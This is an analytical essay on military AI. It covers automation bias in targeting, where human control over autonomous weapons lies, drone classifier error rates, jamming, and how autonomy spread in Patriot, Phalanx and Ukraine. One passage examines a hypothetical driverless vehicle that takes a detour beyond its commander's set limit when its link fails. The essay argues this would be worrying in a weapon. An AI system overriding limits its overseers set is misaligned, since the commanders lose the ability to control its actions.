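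The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those who knew least were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overrate themselves. Their finding suggests that a short introduction to a targeting system could make officers worse at checking it, by giving them confidence without much understanding. This finding fits the experience of Patriot crews, whose training had taught them to trust the software.

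But most participants were ordinary members of the public looking at pictures of aircraft, and nobody died if they were wrong. Professional analysts might be more careful, but they might also be more tired. The participants also formed their own opinion before seeing the software's suggestion, which analysts rarely do. Someone who sees the suggestion first has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiment may understate how much a recommendation influences analysts.

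Research with soldiers has mostly studied their attitudes to AI. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at US war colleges about how far they would trust it in different military roles. Such surveys help predict what officers will accept, but an officer who reports distrusting AI may still approve the 300th target of a shift without opening the file. There seems to be no published experiment in which serving targeting staff review a realistic target list containing known errors under time pressure.

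### Could the software prevent mistakes?

Minab is also the best argument for using more AI. Albergotti argues that software could have caught the error because it can process far more information than a human team. Comparing new satellite images with old ones would have revealed the wall and a separate entrance. Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. Reviewers who noticed anything odd could have asked for computer vision to compare the images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

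This argument is partly persuasive. A program could check every proposed target for schools and clinics without lapses in attention, even when the approver has only 86 seconds. But someone has to ask for that program, and Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools". At Minab, commanders bypassed a simpler safeguard, the alert about old intelligence.

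There is evidence that AI helps with other tasks, such as warning aircrews of threats. According to The Washington Institute, the head of the Air Force's special operations command credits AI with cutting the time needed to deliver those warnings from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But this is little evidence of how well AI would work for targeting, because a false target can kill a family, whereas a false warning may make a pilot turn away unnecessarily.

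A tool that makes each strike more accurate can still increase the total number of mistakes. If it halves the error rate but lets an army attack three times as many targets, the army will make one and a half times as many mistakes. A fair test therefore has to measure both the mistakes per strike and the total.

Armies could run part of that test in exercises. They could plant known errors in a target list, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many errors reviewers catch with and without the software, and with one minute or twenty to decide. For real strikes, investigators would need the software's recommendation, the records the approver opened, the time they took, their decision, and what later turned out to be at the site. They would also need the targets that reviewers turned down, because a good reviewer contributes mainly by preventing strikes.

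The American military may not have kept full records of which strikes used machine learning. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about a man killed when American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A spokesperson replied that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If the military can't separate strikes that used the software from those that didn't, it can't compare their error rates.

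Information about what the strikes hit is also incomplete. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Four months after Minab, the Pentagon had not asked for this review, sources told Cohen. An official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

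## Has human control been lost, or has it moved to before the launch?

The sailor who launches a Tomahawk usually has little say in what it hits, because other people chose the building days or even years earlier. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that humans control these weapons in much the same way. A commander chooses the area, the time, the type of target and the weapon, so nobody has to approve the attack at the last second. Critics reply that a decision made so early rests on older and vaguer knowledge, and that armies have come to accept less and less as "control".

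Both sides are partly right. A commander can have real control before launch, but only by knowing who is in the area, and that control lasts only while the knowledge stays accurate.

### The pilot who never sees the target

Ordinary air strikes support the view that human control has moved to before the launch. Merel Ekelhof studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Her ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), which gives her own view and not the ICRC's, describes a routine strike. An F-16 pilot has orders to attack a military compound on a night of heavy rain with bombs that steer themselves to satellite coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved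 the target. The pilot flies within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. Clouds hide the compound, so the pilot probably never sees it.

Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", has said that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not enough. By that standard, the F-16 pilot may not control the strike at all. Ekelhof thinks people are looking for control in the wrong place. She sees it as "distributed" among everyone who develops the target, estimates the harm, chooses the weapon and sets the restrictions, and thinks the useful question is whether the armed force as a whole controls the important decisions. Just Security gives a similar example from air combat, in which a pilot firing at an enemy fighter beyond visual range has meaningful control despite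 relying entirely on sensors and perhaps having only seconds to decide.

But everyone in Ekelhof's example judged the same compound. When an autonomous weapon searches an area for trucks, nobody judges the particular truck it hits, however many people helped plan the mission. Her example is good evidence that the person at the trigger need not be the one in control, but much weaker evidence that an army keeps control when nobody chooses the target.

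Distributed control can also fail because each person assumes that someone else has checked. Before the Minab strike, an analyst noticed changes at the site, but the analyst's note never reached the planners.

### The order to launch

Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons give most weight to the commander's decision to use them. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban, partly because it saw no fair way to hold anyone responsible for a machine's unlawful attack. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a human always has to program the weapon and decide to use it. If an operator sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers into an area where they mix, the operator commits a war crime, and so does any commander who ordered the attack. The same weapon could be lawful against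 a tank formation in a remote desert.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, call the order to launch the "decisive juncture". The commander has to understand the weapon's range and warhead, and also the value judgements that people have built into its settings. One setting might be the number of civilian deaths the weapon may risk to destroy a tank. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If a commander thinks that destroying a tank does not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, and cannot change the setting, they should not use the weapon.

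This makes it fairly clear who is to blame, but a person can be to blame for an attack they did not control. The operator in Schmitt's example is guilty because they released a weapon whose attacks they could not control.

The philosopher Nathan Wood goes further in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), arguing that people can exercise control itself before launch. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city 50 miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Designers can program a weapon to deactivate itself after an hour. Users can also plan around known weaknesses. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find targets. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to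 be out.

Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. On this view, control requires people only in the policy loop. Wood compares a careless user to someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. That person controls the gun but not where each bullet lands, and is using their control negligently. The comparison probably helps the critics more than Wood, because people nearby are worried about where the bullets land.

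Wood also points out that nobody can call back an artillery shell, and few people think this makes artillery uncontrolled. But a gunner needs to know about much less ground than someone launching a munition that searches for its target. If a gun's shells fall within 50 metres of the aim point, its crew has to know who is inside a circle of less than one hectare, ignoring the blast. A munition that searches everything within five kilometres covers 10,000 times that area. Wood accepts that users will probably need more precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact grow.

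### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the idea of control with command. They start from mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and let them work out how. Most Western armies claim to operate this way. Hepworth and colleagues think a machine could be such a subordinate. They argue that direct control requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful.

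Their main example is a hypothetical rescue. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes and the commander picks one, telling it to put concealment before speed and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

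Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for a rescue it probably is. But they mean the concept to cover all military AI, including weapons, and for a weapon the story is worrying. The commander wanted a say in any long detour and lost it when the link failed. A weapon built on the same principle might relax a limit on where it may attack, to serve the commander's wider purpose, when nobody could stop it. Human lieutenants also exceed their orders, but they can notice that the enemy is surrendering.

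Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that mission command requires communication between commander and robot, so jamming is a problem for command as well as control. A more cautious design for weapons would give a weapon less freedom when it loses contact, whereas the rescue vehicle gets more.

### Could autonomy spare civilians?

Some people defend autonomous weapons for their accuracy, whether or not a human controls them. A weapon that can recognise a truck might spare people an unguided shell would hit. Suppose an artillery crew needs 20 shells to destroy a truck parked near some houses. Most of the shells will miss the truck, and some may hit the houses. A drone that recognises the truck would explode once, next to it.

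Schmitt argues that a ban could therefore leave commanders with only the more harmful weapon. He also points out that people misidentify targets even when they look closely. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to inspect them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

Whether autonomy spares civilians depends on what the army would otherwise use. The autonomous drone compares well with 20 shells, but probably not with a fibre-optic drone whose pilot watches the target until impact. A similar comparison applies in law. According to Schmitt, an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would probably harm civilians less, work as well and not put its operator at significant risk.

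The two kinds of weapon also endanger different people. A stray shell usually hits someone near the target, where the crew could have looked for civilians beforehand, while a weapon that misclassifies what it detects hits someone who resembles the target and may be kilometres away. Schmitt conceded in 2013 that nobody could yet say with authority whether autonomous weapons would be less harmful. The war in Ukraine has not settled this, because there are still no independent figures on how often autonomous drones attack the wrong vehicle.

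### Ten trucks and ninety vans

An invented example helps show when an early decision is good enough. A commander sends drones to destroy the 10 military trucks in an area that also holds 90 civilian vans. The drones' classifier detects 90 per cent of the trucks and mislabels 5 per cent of the vans as trucks. The drones examine each vehicle once and attack everything the classifier labels a truck.

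On average, they attack 9 trucks and 4.5 vans. Of 13.5 attacks, 4.5, or one third, are wrong. If the area held only 10 vans, the drones would attack 9 trucks and 0.5 vans, and about 5 per cent of the 9.5 attacks would be wrong. In general,

share of wrong attacks = *fV* ÷ (*dT* + *fV*)

where *T* is the number of trucks, *V* the number of vans, *d* the share of trucks that the classifier detects and *f* the share of vans that it mislabels.

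The drones and their software are the same in both areas, but the commander who picks the quieter area makes far fewer mistakes. Choosing the area is the kind of control Wood has in mind. To do as well in the crowded area, the classifier would have to mislabel only one van in 180 instead of one in 20. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself in judging whether an army may use it.

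Now suppose that most civilians have fled, so there are only 10 vans in the area at launch, and that civilians start coming home at 40 vans an hour while the drones are in the air. The result then depends on when the drones search the area.

| Time from launch to search | Vans in the area | Expected attacks on vans | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 of 9.5 | 5% |
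| 30 minutes | 30 | 1.5 of 10.5 | 14% |
| 1 hour | 50 | 2.5 of 11.5 | 22% |
| 2 hours | 90 | 4.5 of 13.5 | 33% |

The commander gave the same order in every row, with the same information. Soldiers can also leave. If all the trucks drive away and 90 vans remain, the drones will still attack 4.5 vans on average, and every attack will be wrong.

The example supports the ICRC's objection that users of such weapons know only in general terms what the weapons will hit. Schmitt and Thurnher, who argue the other side, concede much of this. They write that using an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable as time passes since a human last programmed it, partly because daily life in the target area may have changed since anyone studied it.

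The commander's knowledge is also vaguer than the 5 per cent figure suggests. Suppose the classifier misidentifies only one model of van, which made up 5 per cent of the vans in the tests. In a town where a delivery company owns 30 vans of that model, the drones might attack all 30. To foresee this, the commander would have to know about the classifier's weakness and which vans the company drives.

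A person who checks each vehicle just before the attack can make up for some of this ignorance. If they reject two thirds of the wrong targets, they save an average of three vans in the crowded area but only a third of a van in the quiet one. So last-second approval matters most where the commander knew least at launch. The defenders are right that some attacks can do without it, but that doesn't justify an army dropping it wherever it becomes inconvenient.

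### Does routine use lower the standard?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that routine use of air defences made a smaller human role seem normal. Their argument is part of a broader theory that armies change what counts as control simply by using these weapons. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, criticise theories of norms that concentrate on what states say in debates and neglect what they do. A paper for the British International Studies Association (BISA, 2021) says decades of air defence produced a "silent norm" of what counts as meaningful human control. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, adds that diplomats treat autonomous weapons as a future problem, although autonomy in existing weapons has already shaped how states think about human control.

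An army could buy a gun that leaves its operator a few seconds to intervene, and everyone could accept that the operator is in control. If diplomats tried to define human control years later, a strict definition would rule out the gun, so governments would prefer a looser one. Engineers could then build a new weapon that meets the looser definition, even if it attacks trucks on a road instead of missiles over the sea.

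Some of the arguments for autonomous weapons follow this pattern. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that Article 36 originally wanted a legal requirement of human control over individual attacks. Wood rejects that standard partly because it would rule out missile defences and active protection systems that armies have used for years. The objection is sensible, but it makes weapons already in service the measure of what control requires, as Bode's theory predicts. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea operates where there are hardly any vans like those in the invented example, so its safety record is a poor guide to what will happen on a busy road.

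Bode (2025) also writes that several international initiatives now recognise the need for sufficient human control as a principle. This is compatible with the theory, because states can all endorse the word "control" while requiring less of it. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode told the European Research Council that many of the choices that determine control come at the design stage, and that people can change only so much once a weapon is in use.

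But familiarity has not always lowered the standard of human control. The United States had used automatic air defences for years when it decided against fielding LOCAAS, its autonomous munition for hunting missile launchers. The theory is also hard to test. If researchers infer a silent norm from how armies behave, they can't use the norm to explain that behaviour. Better evidence would be internal documents in which officials justify a new weapon by pointing to the control they had accepted for an old one.

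### Which limits survive jamming?

The invented example also suggests which limits a commander needs. A small area lets the commander count the vehicles in it, and a short duration helps keep that count accurate. If the commander will accept no more than one wrong attack in ten, there can be at most 20 vans. With vans returning at 40 an hour, the drones have to finish within 15 minutes of launch. The type of target matters because civilians drive many trucks but very few tanks. Sending fewer drones also limits the damage. Three single-use drones in the crowded area would make one wrong attack on average instead of 4.5, though the share of wrong attacks would be the same.

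For the other two limits, soldiers on the ground can try to keep civilians out, or at least watch the roads, and someone at the controls can call off the attack if civilians come back.

Jamming does not affect a drone's onboard timer, the list of permitted targets or the number of drones. The limit on area holds only if the drone can navigate without satellite signals, because a drone that has lost its position may not detect that it has left the area. If a lookout sees the first civilian vans return, jamming prevents anyone from relaying the warning to the drones. Operators also lose the ability to abort an attack by a drone that depends on radio. A fibre-optic cable preserves that ability, but only as far as the cable reaches.

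Jamming mostly leaves in place the limits that people set before launch, but it removes their ability to correct a mistake afterwards. Schmitt and Thurnher anticipated this in a footnote, saying that commanders who expect jamming should recognise that the launch will probably be their last chance to make a judgement. Such commanders should plan as if nobody could abort the attack, even if the drone has a radio.

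Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest rules under which the required human control would depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. They describe five levels. At the first, a human selects each target and starts each attack, and the machine controls more at each later level. At the fourth, a program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort. If a drone operating at that level loses its link, the human can no longer supervise or abort, so it no longer meets that level of human control, even though the drone itself has not changed.

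In the van example, such rules might let a commander launch drones without further supervision into a desert that scouts have just searched, but require a person to approve each attack on a road with 90 vans. If jamming makes approval impossible, the drones should not attack on that road.

Designers could instead make a drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact. That would keep people in control, but it would also let the enemy stop the drone by jamming it, the problem that led armies to buy onboard guidance. Beyond the reach of a cable, an army therefore has to choose between a drone that jamming can defeat and one that it may be unable to call off. Searching a smaller area for a shorter time makes the second option less dangerous but doesn't remove the choice.

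These limits protect civilians only if the commander wants to protect them. Wood explicitly assumes that users act in good faith. The Russians who planned the strike in Zaporizhzhia seem to have set tight limits on their drone, but the area they chose was a petrol station in a city.

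## Does autonomy spread gradually, or does war push it forward in jumps?

Autonomy has spread both gradually and in jumps. Engineers have mostly made weapons more capable in small steps, in peace and in war, but what commanders allow weapons to do has changed more suddenly, usually because of something that happened in combat.

What a weapon can do, what its users allow it to do, and how many are used can change at very different speeds. Patriot had an automatic firing mode for seven years before a crew used it in combat. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones that can do little without a pilot.

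### Two hypotheses that could fail

The claim that war speeds up autonomy is hard to refute, because there is nearly always a war somewhere to which an advance could be attributed. To be testable, both this claim and the claim that autonomy spreads gradually need to specify what evidence would count against them.

If autonomy spreads gradually, what weapons can do, what crews are allowed to do with them, and the number of weapons in use all increase together in small steps, at about the same pace in peace as in war. The change is not gradual if an armed force owns a working automatic weapon for years, forbids its crews to use it in automatic mode, and then lifts that ban within weeks.

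If autonomy spreads in jumps, militaries leave autonomous capabilities unused until a threat makes commanders permit them, and use then rises fast and stays high. This pattern does not hold if use was already rising at the same rate before the threat appeared, if commanders who face the threat and have a working weapon still refuse to permit its use, or if they give permission and later withdraw it.

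Large numbers alone don't show a jump. Suppose an army uses 1,000 guided drones in the first year of a war, 10,000 in the second, 100,000 in the third and a million in the fourth. The number grows tenfold every year, so the fourth year may need no special explanation, even though a chart of these figures looks almost flat and then shoots up. A jump is a change in the growth rate, and it has to come soon after the event that supposedly caused it.

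### Five cases compared

| Weapon | Possible since | First combat use | Trigger | Later retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | 1973 (prototype), 1980 (in service) | 2024, against a missile at sea | Sinking of the *Eilat*, 1967 | None known |
| Patriot, automatic mode | 1984 | 1991 | Iraqi Scud missiles | 2003, after two friendly-fire shootdowns |
| Harpy | 1990s | Autonomous use not confirmed | Aircraft lost to radar-guided missiles | Harop, shown in 2009, brought back the operator |
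| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | 2023 | 2023 (Russia), on a large scale from 2025 (Ukraine) | Jamming | None known |
| Drones that pick out vehicles or people themselves | After 1991 (LOCAAS tests) | Disputed: Libya in 2020, Chasiv Yar in about 2024 | Mobile missile launchers, later jamming | United States never fielded LOCAAS |

Patriot is the clearest example of a jump. The 1984 guidance against automatic mode was a deliberate choice, since Hawley recalls that some people in the Army had wanted to make it the preferred mode. It went unused until 1991, when crews switched it on to counter Scuds. By 2002 it was the default, although the Army had not fought another missile war in between.

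Even so, the Army had prepared for the change in peacetime by upgrading Patriot against ballistic missiles from 1988. The safety rule dated from when Patriot was only meant to fight aircraft, so pressure was not the only reason commanders dropped it in 1991. The upgrade is a weaker explanation for why automatic mode stayed the default for the next twelve years, which Hawley attributes to complacency after a war that the Army thought had gone very well.

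Phalanx spread much more gradually. The US Navy had a prototype six years after the *Eilat* sank and a production gun after thirteen. The total reached about 900 guns over the 27 years to 2007, an average of 33 a year. Crews had permission to use automatic mode from the start. Navies bought the gun for decades before it shot down a hostile missile at sea, which counts against the idea that armed forces accept automatic fire only after it has proved effective in war.

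But Phalanx is not a pure case of peacetime development either, because the US Navy was responding to a sinking off Egypt in someone else's war. Since a foreign war can start an American programme, peace and war are not separate conditions that we can compare cleanly.

Harpy fits neither hypothesis well. It has existed for about thirty years and several countries have bought it, yet no public evidence confirms that anyone has used it in autonomous mode. Perhaps no threat like the Scuds has yet prompted such use, or perhaps someone has used it that way without saying so. Harop is also hard to explain under either hypothesis, because IAI put an operator back into the loop to make the weapon more useful, without an accident forcing the change.

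### What changed in Ukraine, and when

Both armies began using FPV drones for strikes in early 2023, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. During that year, jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems weighing several tons to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, so individual soldiers and vehicles could have their own. Jamming also cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, from 70 to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

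Onboard guidance came into mass use roughly two years after jamming became widespread. Russia put machine vision on the Lancet-3 in 2023, and Ukraine started buying drones with AI functions in 2024. Axe dates the first large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025, and on the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys to the spring of 2026.

The delay suggests that the technology was not ready to use. Software that tracks an object on video was old, and Harop already had it in 2009, but Ukraine needed a version cheap and light enough for an expendable quadcopter. CSIS reports that the range at which drones could recognise targets grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. It describes gradual progress during the war, as bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets forced developers to take small steps.

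The spread of fibre-optic drones was closer to a jump. Ukraine experimented with them from 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity. Russia then adopted the idea and expanded production in 2024. The technology had existed for about two years before jamming made it valuable enough to build on a large scale. But the pilot controls these drones through the cable until impact. Jamming created demand for any way to get a drone to its target, and autonomy was only one option.

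The effect of Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is harder to date. CSIS calls taking soldiers out of direct combat "an existential necessity" for Ukraine, whose army is much smaller than Russia's. But the shortage built up over years, and there seems to be no published count of drone pilots killed to compare with the spread of guidance modules.

The technology the armies adopted gives a better clue to whether jamming or a shortage of people was the main pressure. Jamming would lead them to automate the last few hundred metres of the flight, where the link fails, while a shortage of people would lead them to automate enough for one person to fly many drones. Terminal guidance, which automates that last stretch, is now common on some types of drone, while swarms are still experimental. Kostiuk and colleagues report that units using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer typically fly three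 to eight drones at a time, and that soldiers at the front remain cautious about larger groups.

Ukraine has also spared soldiers without letting machines make more decisions. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, it attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely.

This points to jamming as the stronger cause, though not conclusively. Terminal guidance also eases the shortage of trained pilots.

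The largest jump of the war was in piloted drones. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and over 70 per cent by 2025. Ukraine had very little drone production at the start of the invasion, but made between 1.5 and 2.2 million FPV drones in 2024, depending on the source. Growth then seems to have slowed. The procurement agency delivered 2.4 million in 2025, although that figure measures one agency's deliveries, not production. Money was one limit, since the Ukrainian government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could make.

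Permission for drones to choose their own targets has not jumped in the same way. Ukraine faces a severe threat and has at least a rough version of the technology, but its official policy still requires a person to decide. This is evidence against the simple version of the claim that war pushes autonomy forward in jumps. The evidence would be stronger if we knew the software worked well, because commanders may be refusing a weapon they don't yet trust. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will eventually push aside human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians, and the reported Ukrainian tests in Crimea make this a reasonable concern.

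### Replicator, a programme without a war

The US Defense Department tried to get similar growth in peacetime. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. The department wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, and said it had drawn on lessons from Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

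By the August 2025 deadline, it had fielded hundreds, according to several current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is secret (The Washington Times, 2025). MeriTalk reports that thousands more were on contract by then, so part of the shortfall was due to late delivery. In the same two years, Ukraine went from making tens of thousands of FPV drones a year to millions.

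The comparison is unfair in some ways. The department sought $300 million for Replicator from the 2023 budget, secured $200 million for 2024 and asked for another $500 million for 2025. Together, that $1 billion would buy a million FPV drones at about $1,000 each. But an FPV drone that flies 20 kilometres is of little use in the western Pacific, and the Congressional Research Service questions whether even the systems chosen for Replicator have enough range. Those systems included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, and reportedly an underwater vehicle.

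Replicator tests how fast a rich country at peace can increase its numbers of uncrewed systems, but it shows little about whether that country will let them attack by themselves. The programme's official label is "all-domain attritable autonomous" systems. "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose, and "autonomous" covers a lot of equipment that does not choose targets, such as the Switchblade, whose operator chooses them.

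*Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, gives an insiders' account of what held Replicator back. They write that it had to proceed without the "wartime dynamics and associated spending mechanisms" that more often drive invention. Since 2011 the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under stopgap budgets, which largely freeze spending at earlier levels. Officials normally take one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose equipment to meet it. The Replicator team did these steps in parallel, and Hicks approved the first selection within four months.

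The Pentagon could speed up its paperwork without a war, but producing thousands of working systems was harder. Responsible Statecraft describes a test off California in which a software fault caused autonomous boats to collide, and drone exercises in Alaska in which prototypes failed to launch, missed their targets or crashed. Not all of these tests were part of Replicator, but they suggest that technical faults were a problem as well as budgets and bureaucracy.

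Hicks and Sherman have an obvious interest in how people remember the programme. They stress that its approach and funding have survived a change of president. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in late 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Supporters also say that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys weapons, a claim that is harder to check than a count of drones.

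### What war changes

Hicks and Sherman compare Replicator with an American wartime success, the armoured vehicles called MRAPs. When roadside bombs were killing soldiers in Humvees, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the department's top purchasing priority and sent tens of thousands to the troops. Casualties were about 75 per cent lower in MRAPs than in Humvees. A former manager of the programme credited consistent support from the top and "an almost unlimited budget".

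MRAPs had no autonomy. If war speeds up the adoption of armoured trucks, FPV drones and fibre-optic cable, the growth of AI guidance in Ukraine may be part of a general wartime rush to buy whatever works. War alone did not produce the MRAPs, either. Gates recalled that no senior civilian or military official supported the crash programme. He also had trouble persuading Air Force leaders to value Predator and Reaper drones, even though troops fighting two wars badly needed them.

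War seems to affect the spread of autonomy in three ways. It brings money and shortens procurement. Developers learn within weeks whether a design works, and they can use footage from Ukraine to retrain their software on what went wrong. War also makes the losses from holding a weapon back much more visible.

A simple model shows how that last change could produce a jump. Suppose commanders permit an automatic mode if

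*pL* > *A*

where *p* is the chance that the attack it is meant to stop will happen, *L* is the number of lives it would then save, and *A* is the number of lives that mistakes in this mode are likely to cost over the same period. Say that *L* is 100 and *A* is 5. In peacetime, with *p* at 2 per cent, permission saves two lives on average and costs five, so the commanders refuse. When war comes and the attack is almost certain, it saves nearly 100, and they agree at once. The weapon has not changed at all.

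Better software could have the same effect more slowly. If engineers reduce *A* from 5 to 4 to 3, commanders still would not allow the mode in peacetime, but once it falls below 2, they would. Steady technical progress can therefore produce a sudden change in policy without any war, so a jump in permission does not prove that a threat caused it.

The numbers are invented, and real commanders don't calculate like this. They may also give more weight to the lives of their own pilots than to those of foreign civilians. But the model fits the Navy's readiness to let Phalanx fire by itself, since mistakes were unlikely over open sea and a single missile could sink a ship. The model also suggests that the Army should have gone back to semi-automatic mode after 1991, when the threat had passed. The Army did the opposite, perhaps because the war had gone well and led it to underestimate *A*.

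### What theories of military innovation predict

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how armed forces take up new methods depends on their "adoption capacity", which is partly financial and partly organisational. The financial part is how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the technology. The organisational part is how far an armed force has to change its habits and how able it is to do so. Older organisations with a narrow idea of their main task find change hardest.

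This theory explains a good deal about Ukraine. Guidance modules are cheap, easy to use and built from civilian parts, so the theory predicts that they will spread fast, including to poor armies. It also explains why money did not speed up Replicator. Hicks and Sherman describe how the US Navy spent years planning a carrier-based surveillance and attack drone, then turned it into a tanker for refuelling piloted jets. They quote analysts who attribute the change to resistance within the Navy, where the original drone threatened the status quo.

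Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity is less helpful with Patriot. In 1984 the Army had the money, equipment and trained crews to use the automatic mode, but chose not to. The theory is about who can adopt an innovation, so it doesn't explain why the Army waited seven years. It also has trouble explaining why the Army then adopted the mode quickly but used it badly, without making the changes to training that it required.

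In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that armed forces rarely change on their own initiative, and mostly do so after a defeat or when civilian leaders intervene because they fear an enemy. Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that peacetime innovation depends on respected senior officers who create careers for younger ones in the new way of fighting, a process that can take a generation. He found that wartime innovation is harder than people assume, because there is little time to learn and armed forces often measure the wrong things.

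Gates and Hicks both intervened in the way Posen describes, but Gates's MRAP programme delivered tens of thousands of vehicles and Hicks's Replicator delivered hundreds of systems. Civilian intervention alone therefore does not explain the result. One difference is that the United States was at war when Gates intervened. Another is that he bought vehicles that manufacturers could already make, whereas Hicks wanted new technology from a young industry.

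Rosen's account fits the Navy's slow and careful work on air defence, and it helps explain why an announcement from the top could not transform the Pentagon in two years. It fits Ukraine badly, because much of the innovation there came from volunteers, start-ups and front-line units, often ahead of official procurement, and they could judge their success fairly well from video of hits. Rosen mainly studied large military organisations that made their own plans, whereas in Ukraine a company can update a drone's software from one month to the next.

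The most direct prediction of jumps comes from research on public policy. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the idea of "punctuated equilibrium" from biology. A small group of specialists usually controls a policy and changes it little. Then an event draws in outsiders who see the issue differently, and the policy changes a lot in a short time. When they later studied budgets, Jones and Baumgartner found the pattern this implies: many tiny changes, a few huge ones, and fewer moderate ones than chance would produce.

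The rules for Patriot seem to fit this theory. They were stable from 1984 until 1991, when they changed abruptly. They changed abruptly again in 2003, and a similar restriction was still in force fourteen years later. But there was no public debate in 1991, and soldiers rather than outsiders changed the practice. The theory is also difficult to refute with the history of a single weapon. It predicts long calm and sudden change, but not when the change will come or in which direction, so almost any history with one large break will seem to confirm it.

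### Permission can fall as fast as it rises

The Air Force restricted Patriot in 2003, during the war, so a war can reduce what commanders permit as suddenly as it can increase it. This contradicts the jump hypothesis's prediction that use stays high.

The retreat was only partial, because the Army kept the automatic mode and put more people between it and a launch. Peacetime retreats have gone further. The United States never fielded LOCAAS and withdrew its early anti-ship Tomahawk. A weapon is easier to give up when no one is fighting with it. In a war, an army that gives up a drone's guidance module loses the attacks that the module makes possible, while the enemy may keep using its own modules.

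Terminal guidance in Ukraine does not yet seem to have prompted a restriction like the one on Patriot. That may be because the drones have caused few accidents serious enough to alarm commanders. It may also be because, when a drone hits the wrong vehicle, the victims are usually behind enemy lines. The Patriot missiles killed allied airmen, so the Air Force had the evidence and a strong reason to act. If restrictions on autonomy depend on who gets hurt, they are a poor safeguard for civilians on the other side.

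### Wars leave better records than peacetime tests

Some of the apparent jumps may only reflect how much more we can see during a war. Armed forces keep most of their tests and internal rules secret, but wars produce wreckage, video and prisoners' accounts. A circuit board found in a crashed drone can reveal ten years of slow development. Researchers can then easily date the weapon's first combat use, but they often have to guess when it became possible.

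The dates in the table also refer to different stages. "Possible since 1984" for Patriot means that the mode was on equipment in the field, "after 1991" for drones that select vehicles refers to tests of a weapon that never entered service, and the Phalanx date is for a prototype. Choosing an earlier or later stage could lengthen or shorten any of the gaps by several years.

Secrecy can also make a peacetime programme look slower than it is. The Pentagon published very few details about Replicator, partly to keep them from China, so outsiders can't follow its progress month by month as they can with some Ukrainian units.

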